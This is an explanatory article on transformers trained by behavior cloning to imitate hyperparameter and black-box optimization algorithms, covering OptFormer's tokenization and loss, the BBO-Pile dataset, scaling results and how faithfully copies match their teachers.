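# Transformers trained to imitate optimization algorithms

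## What does it mean to train a transformer on another optimizer's runs?

Black-box optimization is the search for the input that gives the best output of a function when the only way to learn about the function is to evaluate it, without a formula or gradient. Engineers use it to tune machine-learning systems, and *Position* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2024) lists drug discovery and chemical design among its other uses. Statisticians and computer scientists have been writing algorithms for these problems since the 1950s. More recently, some researchers have recorded the steps existing algorithms take, trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to predict the next step in the record, and then used the transformer itself as the optimizer.

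### Tasks, trials and scores

The standard example is hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are the settings that a learning algorithm does not adjust by itself, such as the learning rate or the number of layers in a network. Testing a choice of settings means training the model with them and measuring the result. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, for which a single test on a small image collection takes more than two hours on one rented cloud machine. Tuning can still be worth the time. According to the same paper, the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, depended critically on hyperparameters that another program had tuned automatically.

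*HPO-B* (Pineda Arango, Wistuba and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a tuning problem with a given search space (the hyperparameters and their allowed ranges) and a given dataset. A trial is one proposed input together with its measured value. The history is the ordered list of trials so far, and a run is a complete sequence of trials by one algorithm on one task. The budget is the number of trials the algorithm is allowed, often about a hundred in this literature.

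Regret is the gap between the best possible value and the value obtained. In an invented task where the best attainable accuracy is 0.90, an optimizer's first three trials give 0.55, 0.75 and 0.70. The regrets are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.20, which sum to 0.70. Someone who only wants one good model at the end will care instead about the best trial so far, which reached 0.75 and is 0.15 below the optimum. The choice between these measures affects how an optimizer should behave, because a bad exploratory trial adds to the summed regret but leaves the best value so far unchanged and only uses up a unit of budget.

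Raw accuracies do not compare well across tasks, so the papers rescale them. Pineda Arango and colleagues divide the remaining gap by the distance between the best and the worst value on the task, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*, the paper that introduced the OptFormer model, turn the scale round. Their score is

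(best value so far − y_rand) / (y_max − y_rand),

where y_rand is the median value of randomly sampled inputs and y_max is the maximum. If the median in the invented task is 0.60, the optimizer above scores (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.5 after three trials. After its first trial it had a negative score, since it had done worse than a typical random guess. One detail is easy to miss: where nobody knows the true maximum, Chen and colleagues use the best value that any algorithm found, so a score of 1 need not mean that the search is over.

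### The teachers

An existing algorithm whose logged runs serve as training data is a teacher. Teachers range from the crude to the elaborate.

Grid search tries the points of a regular grid over the search space, while random search draws points at random. Random search is usually better because it tries more values of each hyperparameter. According to *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a grid with a total budget of B trials over N hyperparameters can include only B^(1/N) values of each. With 100 trials and four hyperparameters, grid search tries about three learning rates, while random search tries a hundred. The grid search that OptFormer was trained to imitate is even cruder. It divides each continuous range into 100 points and goes through the combinations in a fixed order, so on a task with only continuous hyperparameters, the first hundred trials vary just one of them.

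Evolutionary methods keep a population of past trials and propose new ones by altering the good ones. Regularized evolution, one of the teachers for both OptFormer and its 2026 successor BBO-Pile, is a simple example. In the OptFormer version, the population holds 25 trials. At each step, the algorithm draws five of them, changes one hyperparameter of the best at random, and evaluates the result. The new trial then replaces the oldest one in the population, regardless of how well the oldest performed.

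Bayesian optimization uses more computation to choose each trial so that it needs fewer trials. A surrogate model, often a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty at every point), estimates the unknown function from past trials. An acquisition function then scores candidate inputs by how useful they would be to try next. The algorithm evaluates the function at the top-scoring candidate, updates the surrogate and repeats. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends the method for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than about 20 continuous inputs.

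The best-known acquisition function is expected improvement, or EI. Wistuba and Grabocka (2021), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel Surrogates*, write it as the expectation of max(f(x) − y_max, 0), where y_max here means the largest value observed so far. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 0.7, and for some candidate the surrogate predicts 0.6 with probability 0.5, 0.7 with probability 0.3 and 0.8 with probability 0.2. Only the last outcome would be an improvement, and it would be one of 0.1. So

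EI = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

The average prediction for this candidate is 0.67, which is worse than the optimizer's current best. A candidate certain to give 0.7 has a higher average but an EI of zero. EI counts possible gains but not possible losses, so uncertainty can raise a candidate's EI, and this is why Bayesian optimization explores. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) prefer EI to the older rule of maximizing the probability of improvement because EI also accounts for the size of a gain. If the 0.2 probability in the example moves from 0.8 to 0.9, the probability of improvement stays the same, but EI doubles to 0.04.

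These algorithms produce very different runs. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind BBO-Pile, reports the share of each teacher's trials that fell among the best tenth of all settings. On one neural-network tuning task, random search put 9% of its trials there, about the 10% expected by chance. TPE, a Bayesian method that models where good settings lie, put 19% there, and HEBO, a heavier Bayesian method, put 84%. On a second task, HEBO fell to 49% and TPE rose to 43%. No teacher was best across all the paper's benchmark families, so how well a transformer must perform to match its teacher depends on the task.

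### Copying by next-token prediction

Whatever its inner workings, each of these teachers takes a history and returns the next input to try, possibly with some randomness. Each therefore follows a policy, which is a rule that turns a history into a probability distribution over the next input. The policy of random search ignores the history and always returns the same distribution. The policy of regularized evolution puts its probability on inputs one change away from good recent trials.

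A transformer of the kind used here is also a rule that maps a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or numbers) to a probability for each token that could come next. To generate text, a program samples one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. A run can be written as text by listing the settings of the first trial, the measured value, the settings of the second trial and so on. If the model is given a history in this format, the tokens it generates next are a proposal for the next trial, which makes the transformer a policy.

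The model learns to copy the teacher through behavior cloning, which is supervised learning with the teacher's actual next choice as the target. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave the teacher's choice a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.5 it drops to 0.69. Researchers sum this loss over hundreds of thousands of runs or more. The measured values are tokens too, so the model also learns to predict how a trial will turn out.

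The loss does not reward finding good inputs. If a teacher, after a certain history, picks a low learning rate 70% of the time and a high one 30% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, even if the high learning rate always works better. Measured values can influence the model's proposals, because they are part of the history and the teacher reacted to them, but training does not push the model to propose inputs that score higher than the teacher's. The policy of sampling directly from such a model, with no further scoring or selection, can be called the imitated policy.

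### Where the runs come from

Producing many logged runs would be impractical if every trial required two hours of training, so researchers use benchmarks on which an evaluation takes very little compute. HPO-B, which Pineda Arango and colleagues assembled from the public repository OpenML, contains about 6.4 million recorded evaluations across 176 search spaces and 196 datasets. Its continuous version uses a separate regression model for each task to predict the results of settings that were not recorded.

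BBOB is a suite of 24 synthetic functions in five groups, distributed with the benchmarking platform that Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe in *COCO*. Each function comes in many instances, with the optimum shifted and the coordinates rotated, so an optimizer gains nothing from a fixed guess about where the optimum lies.

### From recurrent optimizers to logged runs

Earlier learned optimizers were trained without imitation. In *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, to do black-box optimization without any logged runs. They drew synthetic functions from a Gaussian process and had the network propose up to 100 points in sequence on each. In the simplest version, the training loss was the sum of the function values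 at those points. Because each function's best possible value is constant, lowering this sum is the same as lowering the summed regret. They updated the network's parameters by differentiating the loss through the whole run. This requires functions with known derivatives during training, but afterwards the network uses only the measured values.

In a one-dimensional example, networks trained on the summed loss explored too little and often missed the global optimum. Chen and colleagues got better results by rewarding improvement over the best value so far, using either the observed improvement or the expected improvement under the Gaussian process. The expected-improvement version falls between imitation and direct training on results, since it distills a hand-designed acquisition function into the network but doesn't copy another optimizer's choices. Within the 100 steps used in training,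 the networks were competitive with established Bayesian optimization packages on synthetic functions and hyperparameter tuning, and much faster. On a standard two-dimensional test function, the package Spearmint took 1,239 seconds to make 100 proposals, while the network took 0.1 seconds. *Meta-Learning for Black-box Optimization* (TV, Malhotra and colleagues, 2019) later continued the direct approach by putting discounted regret itself into the loss.

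Chen and colleagues' method had practical limits. They had to train a new network for every number of inputs, and long runs were hard to train on. The training functions also had to be quick to compute, because the network needed fresh evaluations of its own proposals during training. Real tuning tasks take much more computation, but companies that run tuning services already have records of enormous numbers of past evaluations. Chen and Song (2022) report in *OptFormer* that people had used Google Vizier, Google's internal tuning platform, more than 10 million times in five years.

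OptFormer learned from such records, combining about 750,000 runs from Vizier with runs that the team generated by applying seven known algorithms to HPO-B and BBOB. Writing tasks as text also let one model handle search spaces of different shapes. The Vizier records never became public, so Klein and colleagues built BBO-Pile, an open dataset of 557,100 runs by six teacher optimizers on 3,095 tasks, and trained a family of transformers on it.

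Training on regret, which is computed from function values, directly pushes a recurrent network to find better inputs, whereas training on logs only pushes a transformer to match the optimizers that produced them. Chen and colleagues, who built OptFormer, wrote that under behavior cloning its learned policy can "at best" do as well as the original one. Klein and colleagues describe their own models as "bounded by the performance of the original optimizers."

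That claim, which can be called the performance bound, concerns how well the learner can score. A separate claim concerns what the learner will try, and holds that it will rarely propose inputs its teachers would rarely propose. Either claim can be true without the other. An optimizer that always picked the best of the inputs its teacher was likely to try would beat the teacher's score without doing anything the teacher would not do. An optimizer could also depart far from its teacher's habits and score the same or worse.

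## How does OptFormer turn tuning logs into a policy?

How an algorithm's runs are recorded affects what a transformer can copy from it. OptFormer's record of a run consists of metadata, which describes the task and the search space, and a history of trials. Chen and colleagues illustrate the format with a short run by random search on a task named "convnet on cifar10", an image classifier trained on a standard collection of small pictures. The metadata lists the task's name, the metric (accuracy), the goal (maximize) and the algorithm (random search). It also lists two hyperparameters, a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.01 on a logarithmic scale and a choice between SGD and Adam, two common methods for training networks. The history contains two trials. The classifier reached an accuracy of 0.69482429 with a learning rate of 0.0021237573 and SGD, and 0.71642583 with a learning rate of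 0.00038292234 and Adam.

Including the name of the imitated algorithm in the metadata lets one model learn several policies. In the training data, "random search" comes before runs where new trials don't depend on earlier results, while "regularized evolution" comes before runs where new trials change one setting of a good earlier trial. The model can lower its loss by using the name to predict which pattern will follow. A user can then choose which algorithm the model imitates on a new task by writing its name in the metadata, which is why Chen and Song describe the name as a text prompt.

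### From a log to a line of tokens

JSON, a common format for such logs, repeats the field names and punctuation in every trial. A 100-trial run on the example task would take 8,221 tokens in JSON. Chen and colleagues cut this to 584. They name the hyperparameters once, in the metadata, and list each trial's settings in the same order. Recurring keywords such as "algorithm" get one token each. The remaining text goes through an ordinary tokenizer with a vocabulary of 33,000, which splits "cifar10" into three pieces.

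Every number in the history becomes a single integer. For a setting x with an allowed range from x_min to x_max, the formula is

token = int[1000 × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)],

where int drops the decimals. If the hyperparameter has a logarithmic scale, logarithms replace the raw numbers. The base-10 logarithm of 0.0021237573 is −2.6729 and the range runs from −6 to −2, so this learning rate lies (−2.6729 + 6) / 4 = 0.8318 of the way along and becomes token 831. The other learning rate becomes 645. A categorical setting becomes its position in the list of options, so SGD is 0 and Adam is 1.

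The accuracies go through the same formula, but their range runs from the lowest to the highest value in the run. With only two trials, the lower accuracy gets 0 and the higher one gets 999, the top level. The whole history is now

831 0 * 0 | 645 1 * 999

with a star between the settings and the value, and a bar between the trials.

Chen and colleagues aren't concerned about precision as long as there are enough levels. This seems right for the settings, since token 831 covers learning rates from about 0.00211 to 0.00213, a band less than 1% wide. Measured values can lose more precision, because one disastrous trial stretches the range. If the losses in a run ranged from 0.30 to 1,000, for example, each level would cover about one unit. Losses of 0.30 and 0.35 would then share a token, though that difference may be the only one the user cares about.

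A trial with D hyperparameters takes D + 3 tokens: one for each setting, one for the value and two for the separators. In training, the part of OptFormer that handles the history had a fixed window of 1,024 tokens, which is enough for 204 trials with two hyperparameters, 102 with seven, or 48 with eighteen. Some training runs had 20 hyperparameters and 300 trials, of which only 44 fit. On such tasks, the model was never trained to predict a late trial from all the trials before it.

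The window can be longer in use than in training. For 105 trials on a task with 18 hyperparameters, Chen and colleagues set it to at least 2,205 tokens. About half of their HPO-B test functions needed more than 1,024 tokens for 100 trials, and Chen and colleagues take OptFormer's strong results there as evidence that it generalizes beyond its training length. But those results come from a version that also uses the model's value predictions to choose among proposals, so they are weaker evidence about plain imitation.

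If the program stores its intermediate results, the computation needed for one OptFormer proposal grows in proportion to the number of trials, whereas for a typical Gaussian-process optimizer it grows with the cube of that number.

### The loss and the two outputs

OptFormer uses an existing transformer design called T5, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the metadata, and the decoder then produces the history one token at a time. The model has 250 million parameters. Training maximizes the weighted log-likelihood

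L(θ; m, h) = Σ wₙ log P_θ(hₙ | m, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, m for the metadata and hₙ for the nth token of the history. The weight wₙ is 0 for the separators and 1 for everything else. Separators always come at the same places within a trial, so there is little to learn from them. In the worked example, six of the nine tokens count: 831, 0 and 0 from the first trial, and 645, 1 and 999 from the second.

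The loss treats the 1,000 levels as separate categories. If the teacher chose 831, the loss penalizes probability on 832 as much as probability on 5. The model has to learn from the data that neighboring integers stand for similar settings.

Of the tokens that count, those before the star record what the teacher chose, so predicting them is imitation. The token after the star records the value the function returned, so predicting it is regression, the estimation of an unknown function from examples. Even a poor teacher's runs can be useful for regression, since a bad choice of settings still comes with a correct measurement. In their poster about OptFormer, Chen and colleagues sum up the design as "One model, Two output types". Values make up a third of the tokens that count when there are two hyperparameters, but one in nineteen when there are eighteen.

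To get a proposal, a program gives the model the metadata and the history so far and samples the next D tokens. Tokens that do not stand for a valid setting get zero probability. For a continuous hyperparameter, the program spreads the probability of each token evenly over the interval that the token covers, which gives the density

p(x) = 1000 × P(token) / (x_max − x_min).

The probability of a complete proposal is the product of the probabilities of its settings, each conditional on the ones already chosen. If the model gives learning-rate token 831 a probability of 0.02, and gives SGD a probability of 0.7 after that token, the pair has a probability of 0.014. Because the model chooses between SGD and Adam after it has chosen the learning rate, it can imitate a teacher that tends to pick Adam at low rates and SGD at high ones. It could not do this if it sampled the two settings independently.

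Sampling in this way gives the imitated policy. The program then evaluates the function at the proposed settings, adds the measured value to the history and samples the next proposal. This loop doesn't need the model's own value predictions. A program can also use those predictions to rank several candidates before an evaluation, but that makes it a different optimizer from the imitated policy.

### Known and unknown teachers

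Chen and colleagues trained a single model on three sets of runs. The Vizier set has about 750,000 runs on vision, speech, language and robotics tasks, and includes at most the first 300 trials of each. The paper describes this set as the entire Vizier database, but the team's poster reports more than 16 million runs over five years, so the model may have trained on only a small part of the runs Google holds.

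The Vizier records don't contain enough information to tell which algorithm produced each run, so Chen and colleagues treat every run as coming from an algorithm picked at random. The best prediction is then an average of what the possible algorithms would do next, weighted by how well each one fits the history so far. If half the logs came from random search and half from an evolutionary method, the model would start with a blend of the two. After ten trials that each changed one setting of a good earlier trial, almost all the weight would be on the evolutionary method.

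The team generated the runs for the other two sets itself, 10 million on HPO-B with 120 trials each and 10 million on BBOB with 300 each. These runs outnumber the Vizier records by about 27 to 1, and their metadata includes the name of the teacher, the algorithm that produced the run. The seven teachers are grid search, shuffled grid search, random search, regularized evolution, hill climbing, Eagle Strategy and Vizier's own algorithm. Shuffled grid search visits the grid points in random order. Hill climbing changes one setting of its current best input and keeps the change if the result is better. Eagle Strategy moves a swarm of points toward those with better values. Vizier's algorithm, the most elaborate of the seven, is a Bayesian optimizer that scores candidates by an optimistic estimate of their value and searches only near points it has already tried.

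To keep the model from memorizing the BBOB functions, Chen and colleagues randomized their shifts and rotations, varied the number of inputs from 1 to 20, turned some continuous inputs into lists of options, and applied up to nine types of noise. They held out five of the function types for testing, along with 86 HPO-B tasks and 16 Vizier studies from users who joined after the training data ended. During training, they also shuffled the order of the hyperparameters and randomly deleted names and ranges from the metadata so that the model would not depend on them.

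### How scaling can leak the outcome of a run

The range used to scale the measured values comes from the finished run, including trials the model has not yet seen when it must predict the next one. In the worked example, the first accuracy becomes token 0 because it was the worst of the run, which no optimizer could have known after one trial. In a longer run, a 999 at trial 3 would mean that no later trial did better.

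This distorts value predictions because, after a 999, the model can safely predict that nothing higher will come. The scaling can also affect proposals, even though the teacher chose its inputs without knowing the future. In an invented example, a teacher makes two trials and picks the setting for the second by tossing a coin. Setting A always gives a higher value than the first trial, and setting B always gives a lower one. In the scaled logs, the first value is therefore 0 whenever the teacher went on to choose A, and 999 whenever it went on to choose B. A model trained on these logs will predict the coin toss perfectly from the first value. Given a new task where the first value appears as 999, it will always choose B.

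Real teachers and longer runs would weaken the distortion but not change its direction. When a history already contains a 999, the teacher never improved on that trial, so the model learns to continue such histories with less successful proposals. The final range is unknown when the model is in use. If a program scaled the history by the values so far, the best trial would always get a 999, and the model would always continue the run as if it had already peaked.

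OptFormer's remedy is to blur the scale. In training, Chen and colleagues replace each scaled value y, which lies between 0 and 1, with

y′ = s × y + c,

where they draw s at random between 0.3 and 1 for the run, and c between 0 and 1 − s. In the coin example, the first token now falls between 0 and 700 if the teacher went on to choose A, and between 300 and 999 if it went on to choose B. A token of 500 no longer settles the matter. A token of 100 still does, as does one of 900, so the blurring reduces the leak without removing it. Chen and colleagues present the step as a way to make the model robust to a different range on a new function, and they don't discuss it as a leak.

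When using the model, Chen and colleagues set s to 0.6 and c to 0.2. The worst value so far becomes 200 and the best becomes 800, which leaves room for better and worse results. If an optimizer's first three trials give accuracies of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.70, the tokens are 200, 800 and 650. If the fourth trial reaches 0.85, the range widens, and the program rewrites the history as 200, 600, 500 and 800. Before that trial, the highest token stood for an accuracy of about 0.82, so the model could not have predicted 0.85. Chen and colleagues say this limit doesn't matter for tuning if the range is large enough compared with the observed values. But if a run's first few results happen to be close together, even a modest improvement could fall outside the range.

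Klein and colleagues also scale the values in BBO-Pile by the lowest and highest in the run. The model's inputs in use therefore differ from those it trained on, which they call a distribution shift. To address this, they add shortened runs of between 5 and 100 trials to the training data. When a run stops after ten trials, its range comes from ten values, which is close to what a program has available when it requests the eleventh. Later trials still help to scale earlier ones within each shortened run, so some of the leak remains. The method also adds overlapping copies of the same trials to the dataset. Klein and colleagues suspect that this redundancy is one reason their models' loss fell only slowly as they used more computing power.

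### BBO-Pile

Klein and colleagues took BBO-Pile's tasks from public benchmarks. The 557,100 runs work out to 30 repetitions of each of the six optimizers on all 3,095 tasks. Generating them took about 50,600 hours of processor time.

BBO-Pile's teachers are, on the whole, more sophisticated than OptFormer's. Both sets include random search and regularized evolution, but BBO-Pile has no grid search or hill climbing. Its other four teachers, TPE, HEBO, BORE and CQR, are all forms of Bayesian optimization. BORE trains a classifier to estimate how likely a setting is to be among the good ones. CQR predicts a range of possible results for each candidate, draws one result at random from each range and picks the candidate with the best draw.

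The BBO-Pile models are also much smaller than OptFormer, with 2 million to 80 million parameters. They are decoder-only transformers, so a single network reads the metadata and the history as one sequence. Their window is 4,096 tokens, four times as long as OptFormer's training window, and the runs stop at 100 trials. As with OptFormer, the user selects a teacher by changing the metadata. However, the loss counts every token, including separators that are almost fully predictable. These lower the average, so the models' loss figures are not comparable with OptFormer's.

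Klein and colleagues left the task names out of the text. An OptFormer model that has often seen "cifar10" in training could associate the name with settings that worked well there. A BBO-Pile model has to rely more on the search space and the results of earlier trials. Leaving out the names probably does little harm to imitation. When Chen and colleagues gave OptFormer a new task, keeping the teacher's name and the hyperparameter types but removing all other names, descriptions and value ranges, its imitated policy did about as well as before. Only the version that also used value predictions got clearly worse.

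The dataset has 3,095 tasks but limited variety, because two benchmark families, TabRepo and HPO-B, supply 91.4% of them. Both consist largely of results from conventional machine-learning methods on tabular data. Fewer than 270 tasks cover everything else, including neural-network tuning, architecture search and a set of 28 mathematical test functions. Every task has the same number of original runs, so the two families also supply 91.4% of those runs. By Klein and colleagues' comparison, OptFormer's Vizier data covers about 750,000 tasks, more than 240 times as many as this dataset.

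Most of the BBO-Pile benchmarks are tables of recorded results, and an optimizer will often propose settings that are not in the table. When that happens, Klein and colleagues use a nearest-neighbor surrogate, which returns the recorded result for the most similar settings. This is fast and returns only measured values, but it turns a smooth function into flat steps. If a teacher changes the learning rate slightly and the nearest recorded point stays the same, the result does not change. No proposal can beat the best entry in the table, even if it would in a real training run.

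A surrogate of this kind is still useful for imitation, because the teacher's response to a flat step is a real example of its policy that the model can copy faithfully. But the examples cover a narrower range of situations than real tuning would, and the model also learns the surrogate's shape, including its steps, from the values in the history.

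## How faithfully do the trained models copy their teachers?

Researchers can compare a trained model with its teacher in three ways. They can give both the same history and compare what each proposes next. They can run both on the same task and compare their score curves, which plot the best value so far against the number of trials. Or they can compare only the final scores.

Final scores are the easiest to compare but the least informative. After 100 trials on an easy task, most sensible optimizers will be close to the maximum, so a copy could search quite differently from its teacher and still reach a similar score. A score curve also shows how fast each optimizer improved, but not which points it tried.

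Suppose a task has two equally good settings, A and B, and the teacher tosses a fair coin to choose between them. A copy that picks A 99% of the time will have exactly the same score curve. The difference only appears in the probabilities, which researchers usually compare with the KL divergence:

D_KL = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the teacher's probability of proposing x, q(x) is the copy's, and the sum runs over all possible proposals. It is zero if the two policies agree everywhere, and it grows when the copy gives a low probability to something the teacher often does. For the coin-tossing teacher, it is 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.01), or about 1.61 nats.

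Comparing proposals can also miss errors, because the test normally uses histories produced by the teacher. When the copy runs alone, it builds the history from its own proposals, and a few small errors can lead it to histories that the teacher would rarely produce. A score curve from the copy's own run would show some of the resulting harm to performance.

### OptFormer's seven teachers

Chen and colleagues tested OptFormer in all three ways. To compare proposals, they used a two-dimensional version of Griewank-Rosenbrock, one of the five BBOB function types they had held out of training. They gave the model and each teacher the first 39 trials of a run and plotted both distributions for trial 40. The teachers' distributions differ greatly, since random search spreads its probability evenly while grid search has only one possible next point. With only the teacher's name changed in the metadata,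 the model's distributions matched the teachers' well. The plots show the distribution of the second input given the first, so they also test whether the model pairs the two inputs as the teacher does. However, Chen and colleagues compared the distributions by eye on a single function and reported no KL divergence for them.

In a broader test, Chen and colleagues compared scores by running each teacher and its copy on 100 random variants of each of the five held-out functions. At trial 100, the copies of six teachers nearly matched their teachers in both average score and spread between runs. The spread matters because a copy that reached the teacher's average on every run would not reproduce the variation in the teacher's results.

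The exception was Vizier's own algorithm, whose copy did slightly worse on the Lunacek function. Lunacek belongs to a group of BBOB functions with weak global structure, where good values in one region give little information about where the optimum lies. The shortfall matters more than it would for most other teachers because Vizier was the best of the seven optimizers, so users would most want to copy it.

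As on Lunacek, the imitated policy trailed the real Vizier on OptFormer's two main benchmarks, which were 16 functions fitted to the tuning records of Vizier users and 86 HPO-B tasks. It did about as well as, or slightly better than, another Bayesian optimizer that the team had built from a Gaussian process and an optimistic acquisition function. That baseline was weak, and Chen and colleagues attribute its poor results to not having tuned its assumptions for its acquisition function.

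Part of the gap on the 16 user functions may come from the training data. The real tuning records don't name their algorithms, so Vizier's name appeared in the training data only with HPO-B and BBOB tasks, and the model had to apply Vizier's policy to a different kind of problem. This cannot explain the gap on HPO-B, where the model was trained on named Vizier runs from the same family of tasks.

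### BBO-Pile across model and data sizes

OptFormer came in only one size, so its results don't show whether a larger model or more data would close such gaps. Klein and colleagues trained models with 2, 5, 13, 30 and 80 million parameters, on between 200 million and 2 billion tokens. They concentrated on copies of two teachers: conformal quantile regression (CQR), a strong Bayesian method whose proposals depend on the history in a complicated way, and random search, which ignores the history. Because the teachers differ so much, a model that confused them would be easy to detect.

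They ran each original and each copy 30 times on four tasks that the models had not seen. Three used search spaces from the training data. The fourth, tuning the CatBoost learning algorithm on a collection of clothing images, used a search space that was new to the models. Even small models produced recognizably different curves for CQR and random search, and larger models matched the originals more closely. The 2-million-parameter model fell short of CQR on one neural-network task, mostly in the early trials. On the CatBoost task, the 80-million-parameter model needed more than 800 million training tokens to follow CQR closely.

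The validation loss, measured on runs held out of training, improved much more slowly than these curves might suggest. Klein and colleagues fitted a power law in which the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.0157, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 3.5%. This exponent is much closer to zero than those usually found for language models, and the fit covers about 2.6 orders of magnitude of compute, compared with roughly 8 in language-model studies.

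A slowly falling loss doesn't have to mean a poor copy, because even a perfect copy can't predict a random choice. If random search draws a setting evenly from 1,000 levels, the loss on that setting is log 1000, or 6.9, for any model that has learned the policy exactly. The results of the trials are partly unpredictable too. A second fit tries to separate this unavoidable part from the rest:

L = 0.79 + 21.4 N^(−0.38) + 90,000 D^(−0.71),

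where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 0.79 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The largest model trained on the most data reached 0.813, so it would seem to have little left to learn from this dataset. The estimate is rough, however. With the published coefficients, the formula gives about 0.83 for that model, and this error is almost as large as the model's distance from the supposed floor.

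Klein and colleagues then tested whether the copies of all six teachers ranked in the same order as the originals on four benchmark families. Agreement rose with model size and training data but hardly improved after 1 billion tokens. It was highest for the 80-million-parameter model on NAS-Bench-201, an architecture-search benchmark, while PD1, a set of neural-network tuning tasks, remained difficult at every size. Rank agreement is a lenient test of copying, since six copies that all did worse than their teachers by the same amount would still rank in the right order.

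To compare proposals directly, the team generated 40 trials with a teacher, gave this history to both the teacher and the model, and drew 500 proposals from each. They plotted the distribution of each hyperparameter for random search, CQR, BORE and TPE. As training went on, the model's distributions moved toward the teacher's. Like OptFormer's plots, these have no numerical measure of fit. They also leave out HEBO and regularized evolution.

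They also treat each hyperparameter separately, which can hide a serious mistake. A teacher might propose Adam with a low learning rate half the time and SGD with a high learning rate the other half. A copy that chose the method and the rate by independent coin tosses would match both plots perfectly, but half of its proposals would be combinations the teacher never tries. The KL divergence for method and rate together would be log 2, or 0.69 nats.

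The copies also matched their teachers less closely on less familiar tasks. Across all the teachers, the copies often stayed close to the originals on new TabRepo search spaces, but followed them less well on held-out mathematical test functions such as Branin and Eggholder. Klein and colleagues point out that these functions vary much more across the search space. The shortage of similar training tasks may matter as much, since only 23 of the dataset's 3,095 tasks were mathematical test functions that the models could train on.

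The last set of tasks involved tuning DeepAR, a neural network that forecasts time series such as electricity use and car traffic. The team had not used this benchmark family at all during development. The curves again matched less closely than on the familiar benchmarks, although the different teachers remained distinguishable and the final scores were comparable. Judging by the final scores alone would therefore overstate how faithful the copies were.

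### The same scores from different choices

*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured both scores and KL divergence for the same copies. Its tasks are tree searches, which differ from hyperparameter tuning but have the same loop of choosing and measuring. The search starts at the root of a hidden tree in which only a few end states carry any reward. At each step, the algorithm picks an unvisited state whose parent it has already visited, and receives a noisy estimate of the average reward below that state and a list of the state's children.

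The team used two environments, each with a budget of 50 steps. The first was a set of random trees of depth 6 in which every branch splits in two and eight end states carry rewards. The second was a maze on a 4-by-4 grid with several goals and walls in 40% of the cells. Each state in the maze is a whole path from the start, which makes the maze a tree.

There were six teachers. Uniform leaf sampling picks any available state at random, and greedy leaf sampling picks one whose parent had the highest estimated value. The remaining four, the path-based teachers, go back to the root at every step and walk down the tree until they reach an unvisited state. They differ in how they choose a branch: at random, by the fewest visits, by the highest total value, or by UCT, a rule that balances value against visits. UCT takes the branch with the highest

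v / n + 0.1 × √(log(2N) / n),

where v is the total value found below the branch, n is the number of visits to it and N is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favors branches that the search has neglected.

Kim and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out these policies exactly. Their construction for greedy leaf sampling has three layers. The first marks the states the search has visited, the second finds the unvisited states and copies to each its parent's value, and the third picks the highest of those values. The construction represents each token as a vector of length 10 + TB, where T is the step budget and B is the largest number of branches at a state. For the path-based policies, it uses 12 layers and vectors of length 26 + 7TB. With 50 steps and two branches, these lengths are 110 and 726.

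The theorems concern an idealized transformer that has no normalization layers, attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, and can compute any function in the part that processes each token. The vectors must also grow with the budget, so a network built for 50 steps would not necessarily work for 500. Most importantly, the proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on logged runs will find them.

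The team trained eight-layer transformers on runs from 200 problems and evaluated them on ten new ones, with 100 runs each. They compared the transformers with their teachers on six measures, including how often a search found the highest reward, how soon it did so, and how far it moved through the tree between steps. The transformers matched their teachers on all six. In most cases, a transformer's results were closer to its own teacher's than to any other teacher's.

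Kim and colleagues then fed the teachers' histories to the copies and compared the copies' probabilities for the next choice with the teachers'. The KL divergence was low for the two leaf-sampling teachers but much higher for the path-based ones. They conclude that the copies of the path-based teachers probably don't fully reproduce the teachers' behavior, even though their scores match.

The team offers two explanations. One is that the logs left out the walk down the tree. The transformer in the theorem outputs each branch of the walk before it selects a state, but the team's models were trained on only the final choice and had to compute the whole walk in one step. The proof for path-based teachers therefore doesn't cover these models.

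The other explanation is that the teachers are random and that the order of some choices makes little difference to the result. This explains the matching scores, since a search that will visit two branches anyway loses little by visiting them in the wrong order. It explains the high divergence less well. Two identical random policies have a divergence of zero, and the models copied uniform leaf sampling well, even though it is as random as a policy can be here.

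Some of the divergence comes from the measurement. Kim and colleagues estimated the teachers' probabilities by repeating each choice 100 times. If a teacher chose evenly among 30 states, sampling noise in 100 draws would give even a perfect copy a divergence of about 0.15 nats on average. The missing walk is still the better explanation for most of the divergence.

The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on search runs that another language model made with the help of UCT. The task was to find a route from one academic paper to another. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 26% to 50%, and letting the real UCT choose each next paper raised it to 55%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about eight percentage points, so the experiment is too small to show whether the fine-tuned model had fully learned the algorithm.

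### What makes a teacher hard to copy

An algorithm may choose its next step using information that the log doesn't contain. Many of OptFormer's teachers don't do this. Hill climbing works from its current best input, which is in the log, and the population in regularized evolution is the last 25 trials. Eagle Strategy, however, moves the points of a swarm, and the log doesn't record which point produced which trial. OptFormer's copy still matched Eagle Strategy's scores, so some missing information is tolerable.

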